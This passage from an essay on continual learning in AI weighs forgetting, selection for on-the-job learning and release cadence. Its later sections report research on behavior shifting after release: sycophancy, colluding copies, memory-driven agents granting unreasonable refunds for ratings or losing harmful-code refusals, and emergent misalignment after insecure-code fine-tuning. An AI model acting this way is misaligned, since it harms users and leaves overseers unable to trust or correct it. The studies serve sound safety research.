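| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27–31% |
| Supervised, with 24 varied examples per fact | 46% |

Again, learning from its own answers helped the model remember, but varied examples helped more. The model's size may partly explain why distillation did worse here than in the experiments by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues. The task also differed in that each of the twenty facts required a separate round of training.

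In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. How well it remembered the first fact depended mainly on how they taught the later ones. It answered about 46% of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts with varied examples, and about 8% when they used repetition. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. When the model could no longer answer any questions about a fact, a statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that came from learning it. As with the parasitic wasps that seemed unable to make fat, a test of behavior alone would have overstated the loss.

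Forgetting may also have a more specific cause that developers can address. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that it was concentrated in the weights that score possible next tokens, particularly for tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Repairing the same weights afterward recovered less than 5%, so the fix has to be applied during training.

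Other researchers let part of a network's weights change while it is in use. In *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, Chaudhary (2025) added "fast weights" that start at zero for each new sequence and change at every step, while the ordinary weights stay fixed. (In test-time training, a related approach, the ordinary weights typically change too.) The fast weights helped small Transformers copy a sequence after a delay, but the networks learned five pairs of cues and rewards slightly better without them. On a handwriting task with five choices, the best version was right only 24% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the fast weights are reset, the network keeps nothing from one sequence to the next, so this design avoids the dilemma without solving it.

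### Is forgetting curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the ImageNet experiment, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He proposes that a network learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights would barely change with a new example while a few would change a lot. In the garden example, a step size of 0 for the first weight and a larger one for the second would lead to weights of 1 and −1, which solve both tasks. Sutton would also add random new units, as in continual backpropagation.

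Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, says developers couldn't simply apply these algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else. Sutton says they hope to build such a system in the next couple of years.

So far there is little evidence that Sutton's proposed remedy works against forgetting. The main published success of continual backpropagation was against loss of plasticity, and the researchers deliberately excluded forgetting from the 100-class experiment. O'Neill and colleagues found that forgetting is still severe with current methods, but they didn't test Sutton's. Learned step sizes, like elastic weight consolidation, slow changes to important weights, so they may run into the same difficulty when tasks accumulate.

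A network's size also sets a limit that no training method can remove. The garden network has two weights, so it can meet two independent requirements exactly, but generally not a third. Larger networks can meet far more, yet Sutton and Javed themselves argue that the world is much too complex for any network to represent fully. A network that keeps learning must therefore eventually forget something. A cure could at most prevent needless forgetting and limit the rest to what the network is least likely to need.

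### Biological costs and training problems

A network loses accuracy when it learns step by step instead of training on all the same data at once. This loss is the nearest equivalent to a biological cost of plasticity, and Dohare and colleagues measured it using 100 kinds of images.

Some burdens of continual learning resemble the biological costs of plasticity. Stored examples and extra modules take up resources even if the old tasks never return, much as a brain uses energy when there is nothing to learn. Self-distillation requires extra computation, much as learning takes an animal time and energy. Protecting old weights is closer to a limit of plasticity, because it can prevent the network from finding the best solution to a new task.

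Forgetting partly resembles the effect of genes that influence several traits, where a change that improves one trait can harm another. But much of the forgetting comes from the order of training, since mixing the tasks can prevent it without a larger network. Loss of plasticity seems to come mainly from the training method, at least in the image networks, where resetting a few units prevented it. It also differs from organisms' loss of unused plasticity, because these networks became worse at learning while constantly learning.

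## Are successive AI models selected for learning on the job?

Even a model that forgets some of what it learns can be useful if it adapts to a customer's work better than a fixed model does. If customers and developers prefer such models, each generation might be better at learning on the job than the last. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Model versions differ in how well they adapt after release.
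2. Successors inherit this ability from the versions that developers keep.
3. More adaptable versions attract more users, or developers favor them for some other reason.
4. Users' work changes over time, or differs between users, in ways that training can't anticipate.
5. Nothing cheaper meets the same need.

Most of the evidence concerns learning through context and stored notes, because the weights of released models normally stay fixed.

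### How much models differ

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models improve with experience. Each of its six tasks is a long series of related problems with a hidden structure that a model can discover only by working on them. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The model can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables and columns change, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

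A strong model could score well without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system both with its experience of earlier problems and without it, and calculated the gain:

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *r* is the average score and *r*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score. If the maximum is 1, a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.65 has a gain of 12.5%, and one that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has a gain of 25%, although its scores are lower. The table shows the results for models that simply kept their whole history in context.

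| Model | Released | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |

The models clearly differ, but the later ones did not learn better. Five models from different product lines, released within five months, are too few to show a trend in either direction.

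The software around a model mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with Mem0, a system that automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, but only 7.8% when it kept its own notes. Customers who want a better learner could therefore switch memory systems and keep the same model, which would put no selection pressure on the weights.

Anthropic's comparisons look more like a trend. When its models played the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to a file of their own notes improved the performance of Claude Fable 5 three times as much as that of Opus 4.8. Fable was released in June 2026, twelve days after Opus 4.8. This result comes from one game, and the difference may not be due to Fable's later release, because Fable belongs to a more capable class of models than Opus. Snorkel AI, which helped create Continual Learning Bench, says Anthropic also used the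 benchmark to show that Fable did better than systems built on Opus or Sonnet.

### What a successor inherits

Older models help build newer ones. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction under human supervision.

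Even if a model writes its successor's code, the successor is more likely to inherit an ability to learn through the network design, data and training tasks that a developer reuses because they worked last time. Writing the code doesn't in itself pass on that ability.

Selection for learners requires only that the ability to learn be inherited. Mery and Kawecki's flies inherited a better memory without inheriting their parents' memories of bitter pineapple. AI models could inherit both the ability and what earlier models learned from their users. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, has suggested that copies of a model might do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind", a central model trained on all of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reports this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), expects diminishing returns, because the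 millionth copy working as a consultant is unlikely to see much that the others missed.

Privacy also limits this kind of inheritance. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks, but says it won't train new models on that traffic.

### Replacing the model instead

The premise that no cheaper alternative to learning would suffice is the easiest to attack, because a developer can replace a fixed model before it goes out of date. Frequent releases might then substitute for learning on the job.

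Suppose that the best way to do a job has a 0.98 probability of staying the same from one week to the next, and that a fixed model is right only until the first change. The probability that it is still right after *k* weeks is 0.98<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose also that a learner is right often enough to average 0.85 after subtracting a penalty for learning. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Time between releases | Average age of the fixed model | Fixed model at that age | Learner |
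|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 weeks | 59% | 85% |
| 16 weeks | 8 weeks | 85% | 85% |
| 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 92% | 85% |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 96% | 85% |

The learner does better than a model that the developer replaces every year but worse than one replaced every month. (Averaging over all the weeks of the year, instead of using the average age, gives the yearly model 63%.) With these numbers, the learner and the replaced model do about equally well when releases are 16 weeks apart.

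Some developers already release models faster than that. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, is dated July 24, about eight weeks later.

However, a new release is only as current as its training data. If the data are already 26 weeks old when the model comes out, a model replaced every month works with information that is 28 weeks old on average. It is then right 57% of the time, and the learner again does better. Developers can supply newer information through a search tool, but using the results is a form of in-context learning.

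The result also depends on the speed of change. If the weekly probability is 0.995 instead of 0.98, even the yearly model is right 88% of the time. If it is 0.9, the monthly model is right only 81% of the time.

Replacing a model can also create work for its users. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, developers who told earlier Claude models to verify their work should drop those instructions for Opus 5, because they make it check too much. If each switch took a user half a week, a release every four weeks would take up an eighth of the user's time and reduce the monthly model's 96% to about 84%, just below the learner's.

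### Private differences

Releasing models more often helps them keep up with changes over time, but not with differences between users. Suppose half of all companies store prices in cents and half in dollars, and nothing outside a company's own database shows which it does. Without checking the database, a model is right half the time, however recently it was released. In the two-action model, *f* is therefore 0.5 regardless of how often the developer releases a new version. Similarly, in the simulations of producers and scroungers, unequal abilities favored learning even in a stable environment.

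Most jobs combine public and private knowledge. If a share *s* of decisions depends on private facts of this kind, the monthly model is right

$$0.96(1-s) + 0.5s$$

of the time. This falls below the learner's 0.85 once *s* is more than about 24%.

Patel argues that such knowledge makes up much of most jobs. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But laboratories prepare slides differently, and Patel thinks it isn't worth building a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory. He adds that one person's tasks change from day to day.

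He also considers the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is cheaper than having every copy learn it on the job. Which is cheaper depends on how many customers need the skill. If adding a skill to a model costs as much as teaching it on the job for 100 customers, training is cheaper for a skill that 1,000 customers need, such as using a web browser, but teaching on the job is cheaper for one that only 20 need. Patel accepts that developers should build in common tools.

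Privacy restrictions strengthen the case for learning on the job. If a developer isn't allowed to train on customers' data, it can't build their private conventions into the next release, even if many customers share them. A model that learns within one customer's own system can pick up that customer's conventions without the developer training on the data.

The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues shows that some real work depends on private facts and that models can improve at it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic. But the benchmark doesn't show how common such work is, because Asawa and colleagues chose the tasks for their hidden structure.

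### Is a long context enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an early 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*) that a model can learn private facts by reading them, without changing its weights. A new programmer might take six months to learn a company's code, he said, but a model can read the code into its context. He said he did not hear many complaints that Claude lacked experience at a particular company.

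Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code already contains so much of what a worker needs to know. He contrasted it with choosing clips from his interviews, which he said models might do "seven-out-of-ten" well. He said he still hired people for this because he couldn't help a model get better at it over time. Amodei and Patel disagree here mainly about how many jobs have the relevant experience written down, or could easily have it recorded.

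Amodei places AI training between biological evolution and human learning. He compares in-context learning to what people learn on the job, but calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks broad training and in-context learning together may be enough for AI to surpass people at most work. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, which he saw a good chance of solving within a year or two.

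He regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. He estimates that a million tokens can be equivalent to days of human learning. If a million tokens equals one working week, six months of experience would take about 26 million. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year, and at that rate they would go from 1 million to 26 million tokens within a year. But Patel pointed out that they had grown little in the previous two years or so, after reaching 128,000 tokens in 2023. Growth from 128,000 to a million in two years is slightly less than threefold a year, and at that rate reaching 26 million would take about three more years. Epoch AI also warns that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

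Continual Learning Bench provides some evidence for each side. Keeping the whole history in context worked better than most of the specialized memory systems, as Amodei's view would suggest. But even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Some models kept mistaken early conclusions even after being told their answers were wrong, and a longer context would not necessarily fix that. The researchers didn't test methods that update the weights. Asawa told Snorkel AI that he expects such methods can ultimately improve performance more than managing the context better can.

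Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In his essay, Patel also infers that developers don't expect to solve it soon, because they pay for practice environments that teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets. He thinks this would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job. The inference is weak, because a learner still benefits from a good starting point, and Patel himself favors building in skill with common tools. Amodei says the environments are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill.

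Sutton objects to treating learning as a phase that ends before a model is deployed. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital. He and Javed conclude that an agent must keep updating what it knows because the world is complex, but this leaves open whether the updates should come from the model's own experience or from frequent releases.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, discuss why AI might still not have transformed society by 2036. Millidge thinks this outcome is unlikely, but he would explain it mainly by models failing to generalize and continual learning remaining unsolved. Schulman agrees and describes a repeating cycle in which a new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He also blames weak judgment and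 poor self-checking. If customers choose models during that first month, they have little chance to reward one that would have kept improving.

Several of these people have a commercial interest in the answer. Amodei's company sells models with fixed weights and long contexts, while Sutton and Schulman work at companies that are developing continual learning or customizable models.

In December 2025, Patel predicted that developers would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. The first prediction has largely come true. Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes two models released in July 2026 as designed for continual learning: Inkling from Thinking Machines and Macaron V1 from the Chinese company Mind Lab. According to the article,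 no team has yet completed the full cycle, in which a deployed model acts, picks out what is useful in its experience and writes it into its own weights.

### What customers and investors pay for

Investors are betting on demand for such systems. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025, and Mind Lab's parent company has raised $50 million. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on another company in this field in November 2026. The founders of Engram, a company featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights and imagine everyone having a model that is always training. These investments reflect the demand investors expect rather than choices customers have made. Thinking Machines, for example, raised its money a year before it released Inkling.

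Acquisitions of companies with working products are somewhat better evidence. In September 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave bought OpenPipe, which turns records of a product's use into training data. Two other companies that specialize in further training existing models, Predibase and Adaptive ML, were acquired between July 2025 and June 2026.

Inkling is a clearer case of a developer favoring adaptability. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available, even among those with downloadable weights, and offers it as a base for customers to train further. The company's training service also supports open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a speaker from the company Trajectory advises businesses to get comfortable with open weights if they want their AI agents to improve with use. But a model that engineers can easily retrain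 doesn't necessarily learn well by itself, so customers may be selecting only for ease of retraining.

A developer can give every customer separate weights without storing a full model for each. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Macaron V1 combines a frozen model of 744 billion weights with four adapters of a billion weights each. If each weight takes two bytes, the frozen model needs about 1.5 terabytes of storage and each adapter needs 2 gigabytes. Serving 1,000 customers would take about 1,500 terabytes with separate full models, but only about 3.5 terabytes with one shared model and 1,000 adapters. The hosting company Fireworks AI can already keep hundreds of adapters on one base model and choose among them for each request.

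Training is a larger obstacle than storage. Mind Lab reports that adapters cut the computation for reinforcement learning on a trillion-weight model to about 10% of what full training needs, but each customer still needs suitable data and a way to tell good results from bad ones. Founder Park suggests keeping facts in context, storing proven procedures as tools, and training only recurring, fairly stable behavior into the weights. This matches the theory that stable conditions favor changes in the weights.

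Some customers have reasons to prefer a model that doesn't change. A bank that has approved a model for handling complaints may have to approve it again if its behavior shifts. If a model has learned from a customer's staff and then makes an expensive mistake, it may be unclear whether the developer or the customer is liable. Adapters reduce the first problem because a customer can return to an earlier adapter, but they don't settle who is liable or remove concerns about privacy. Those concerns matter enough commercially that Trajectory discusses how to learn from interactions without training on customer data.

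### Breeding and natural selection

Developers choose which models to build on, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection. They also train models directly for the abilities they want.

An equation by George Price, who also helped to devise the Hawk-Dove game, separates these two influences. Let *a* be a model's ability to learn on the job, *w* the number of successors based on it, and δ the average difference in ability between those successors and the model itself. From one generation to the next, average ability changes by

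$$\Delta\bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\delta)}{\bar{w}}$$

The first term is selection, which is positive if better learners have more successors. The second is change between a model and its successors, including anything engineers add on purpose.

Suppose three models have gains of 10%, 20% and 30% and leave zero, one and two successors, respectively. If the successors were identical to the models they came from, the average gain would rise from 20% to 26.7%. If training also adds 5 percentage points to each successor, the average rises to 31.7%. Of this 11.7-point increase, selection accounts for 6.7 points and design for 5. If each model had exactly one successor, any increase would come from design alone.

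Improvement across generations would therefore not show selection for learning. Even if better learners had more successors, customers might have chosen them for their programming ability, which may be correlated with the ability to learn. De Lisle and Rowe raised the same problem about plastic organisms that are also good at finding food. A researcher would need to compare models that are about equally good without experience, and check whether those that gain more from experience attract more users or have more successors. With only a few developers and a few major releases a year, chance could also produce an apparent trend.

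The measurements would have to cover several generations of the same product line, keep the tasks, memory system and budget the same, and include scores with and without experience. Public data fall well short. Epoch AI has a game benchmark in which a model plays eight rounds to learn, then two that are scored. But since September 2026 it has analyzed its learning results internally instead of publishing them as interactive charts, and it hasn't rerun most older models under the current rules.

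The public leaderboard for Continual Learning Bench has a similar gap. Its top four entries still use Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models lead another benchmark on the same Snorkel AI page. Fable is not among the four, although Snorkel AI says it outperformed systems built on Opus and Sonnet.

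## How model behavior shifts with experience after release

A model that learns after release can also pick up habits its developer didn't intend. Continual Learning Bench measures gains in skill, but other studies have measured changes in behavior, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or agrees with a user who is wrong. Some of these changes come from the model's context or stored memory, and others from fine-tuning or updates based on users' feedback.

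### Accumulated context

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues tested whether models change their opinions as text builds up in their context. The models answered a set of questions, carried out a task, and answered the same questions again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. In the others, a model read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures or did its own web research on them. The questions for these tasks covered 51 political issues, such as gun control. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

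| Model | After ten rounds of debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these changes could be random. If a model chooses one of two answers 80% of the time, two attempts will differ 32% of the time even if it has learned nothing. The main results don't include a baseline in which the models answered twice without any new experience in between. The research task provides a rough baseline for GPT-5, which changed only 1.7% of its political answers after research, so randomness can explain little of its 13.5% change after reading. The debates have no similar check. The researchers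 also chose risky requests that one model accepted and the other refused, and a model may be easier to move on these than on most questions.

The models' actions changed too. When a task required choosing a tool that implied a position, GPT-5 changed its choice 40.6% of the time after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 40.0% of the time, although it changed far fewer of its stated opinions.

The general slant of a text seems to affect a model more than particular passages do. In a smaller test on ten topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative works. When Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each topic, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its answers.

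Afonin and colleagues found that examples of harmful answers on a narrow subject, placed in a model's context, could lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult, and then asking it 64 other questions. Another model graded the answers, and people checked a sample without knowing which condition each came from.

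The model gave harmful responses less than 1% of the time when the advice was presented as documents, and 30 to 32 percentage points more often when the same advice was presented as an assistant's answers. In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off the user's social support. When the prompt told the model to continue in the style of the documents, it gave harmful answers to 54% of a stricter set of questions. It gave none when harmless documents of the same length came with the same instruction, so neither the length nor the instruction was enough by itself.

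The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1, and Liu and colleagues found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Even in Gemini, the financial advice had the most effect with two to eight examples and less in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. In tests where 40% to 56% of answers had been harmful, describing the added text as untrusted evidence in a system message, which ranks above a user's instructions, reduced the rate to zero.

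### Rewards within the context

A model can also change its behavior in response to a record of its own rewards. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, had models solve mathematics problems either by direct reasoning, with a 0.2-point penalty, or with a coding tool, with a 0.7-point penalty. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool therefore raises the expected score on a hard problem if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, but it usually lowers the expected score on an easy one.

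The researchers had the models work through up to five easy problems, added the results to their context, and then tested them on hard ones. Two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use the tool.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
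| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on pairs of good and bad answers | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The extra training made the models use the tool more at first, but five easy problems were enough to undo this. The version trained by reinforcement learning then used the tool less than the original model did. The models applied a lesson that was true of easy problems to hard ones. The experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from a more representative mixture of problems. It also tested for a poor decision, skipping a useful tool, rather than for misconduct.

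In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B chose whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the others kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, the original model chose to collude 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% and 35.7% for two versions trained not to. All the copies could see earlier results, and over three rounds collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough, but failed attempts discouraged it when six or eight were needed. Learning from reward can therefore weaken or strengthen the intended behavior, depending on what the environment rewards.

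### Stored memory

A misleading conversation normally stops affecting a model when the session ends. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that with stored memory, a user's belief can influence later answers without the user repeating it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and stored summaries of the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of requests without the stored strategies but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

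Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9%. The study compared the agent with one that had no memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a long prompt about getting code to work. Unrelated text of the same length would have been a useful control. Since the weights never changed, deleting the memory should restore the original behavior.

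Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories of past experiences in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings in the past, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant reassured a gunshot victim and advised them to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the result shows that bad memories can mislead a model but doesn't measure how often models form them.

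In one experiment, researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service, during which an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its own memory. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Some time in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The researchers tested it on only ten questions at a time, so the exact rates of unsafe behavior are uncertain, but the refund recorded in the logs is a plausible cause of the change.

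Memories can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as the inappropriate influence of a user's stored beliefs or attributes on an answer that should be neutral and factual. In *Memadapter* (2026), adding even accurate and relevant memories reduced models' accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without memory, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these wrong answers followed the memory.

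The test questions came from benchmarks designed to detect this kind of failure, so mistakes are probably less common in everyday use. Sycophancy also depends on what a system stores. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that on moral questions, one memory system, Zep, had a sycophancy rate of 24.8% when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view and 15.7% when the assistant had challenged that view. In all the systems tested, sycophancy dropped sharply if the user had admitted the mistake. The risk is greater when an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself. According to *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), the claim then becomes harder to control, and the agent reuses it even outside its original subject.

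### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects can appear in any later conversation. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, or harmful in ways its developer did not intend, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

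Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code apparently didn't either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the effect depends on both the code and the situation in which the model learns to write it. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

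In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed that harmless training data can counter the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But some of the misalignment returned when they asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled that training.

| Fine-tuning of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers in the coding format |
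|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing harmless conversations into the training data hid most of the misalignment, while training on them afterward removed nearly all of it in both formats. The "teach a class" models also had hidden misalignment, and the GPT-4.1 versions gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled the classroom requests.

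Researchers can partly predict how far the misalignment spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal responses to new questions with its responses to the fine-tuning data, before fine-tuning it. The more similar they were, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Presenting the same content in another format, such as medical advice written as code, roughly halved the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterward. These results suggest that fine-tuning changes behavior most on material similar to the fine-tuning data, rather than giving the model an entirely new character.

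A model can also become less safe when it trains on tasks it made up itself. Shao and colleagues found this in every self-trained model they tested, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. For one model with 7 billion weights, further safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

Small differences in the data can make such experiments misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and the second round of risky training seemed to have little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training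 could misalign the model again.

### How canalized is trained behavior?

If context corresponds to environment and weights to genes, a model's canalization also needs to be tested separately against changes in each. Some behavior seems well canalized against context. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept answering safely after reading the eight pieces of reckless advice. GPT-5's views on moral dilemmas and risky requests were much less stable.

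The models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations had something like cryptic variation. They behaved almost the same as the original GPT-4o on ordinary questions, but the coding format exposed the difference, much as heat exposed hidden differences among Waddington's flies.

Changes to the weights can have large effects. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, yet a few thousand examples were enough to alter GPT-4o's behavior. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this follows from the small amount of data in safety training. In their theory, a small amount of further training changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

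$$|D_i| \times \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

Here |*D<sub>i</sub>*| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is how much further the model's predictions move from that dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as safety training, the same disturbance would move the model 1,000 times as far from its safety training as from its pretraining. The result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers say this assumption needs testing.

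In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training had the highest safety scores at first but also lost their safety fastest, though the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behavior. In other tests, the initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that the behavior is well canalized.

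However, Ji and colleagues trained the models directly on the opposite behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary use or neutral training would move a model back toward its pretrained state. They also used small models from 2023 and 2024.

Fine-tuning is a harsher test of canalization than random mutation because it changes the weights specifically to produce the new behavior. A closer counterpart to mutation would be to change the weights at random and measure how much change the original behavior survives. A behavior could survive large random changes and still be easy to alter by fine-tuning.

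### Feedback from users

Developers can also use users' reactions to train the next version of a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

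The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer's advantage is

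$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

In an invented example, training favors honesty when ratings make up less than a third of the reward, and flattery when they make up more. The example illustrates how a useful signal can do harm when it counts for too much.

The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

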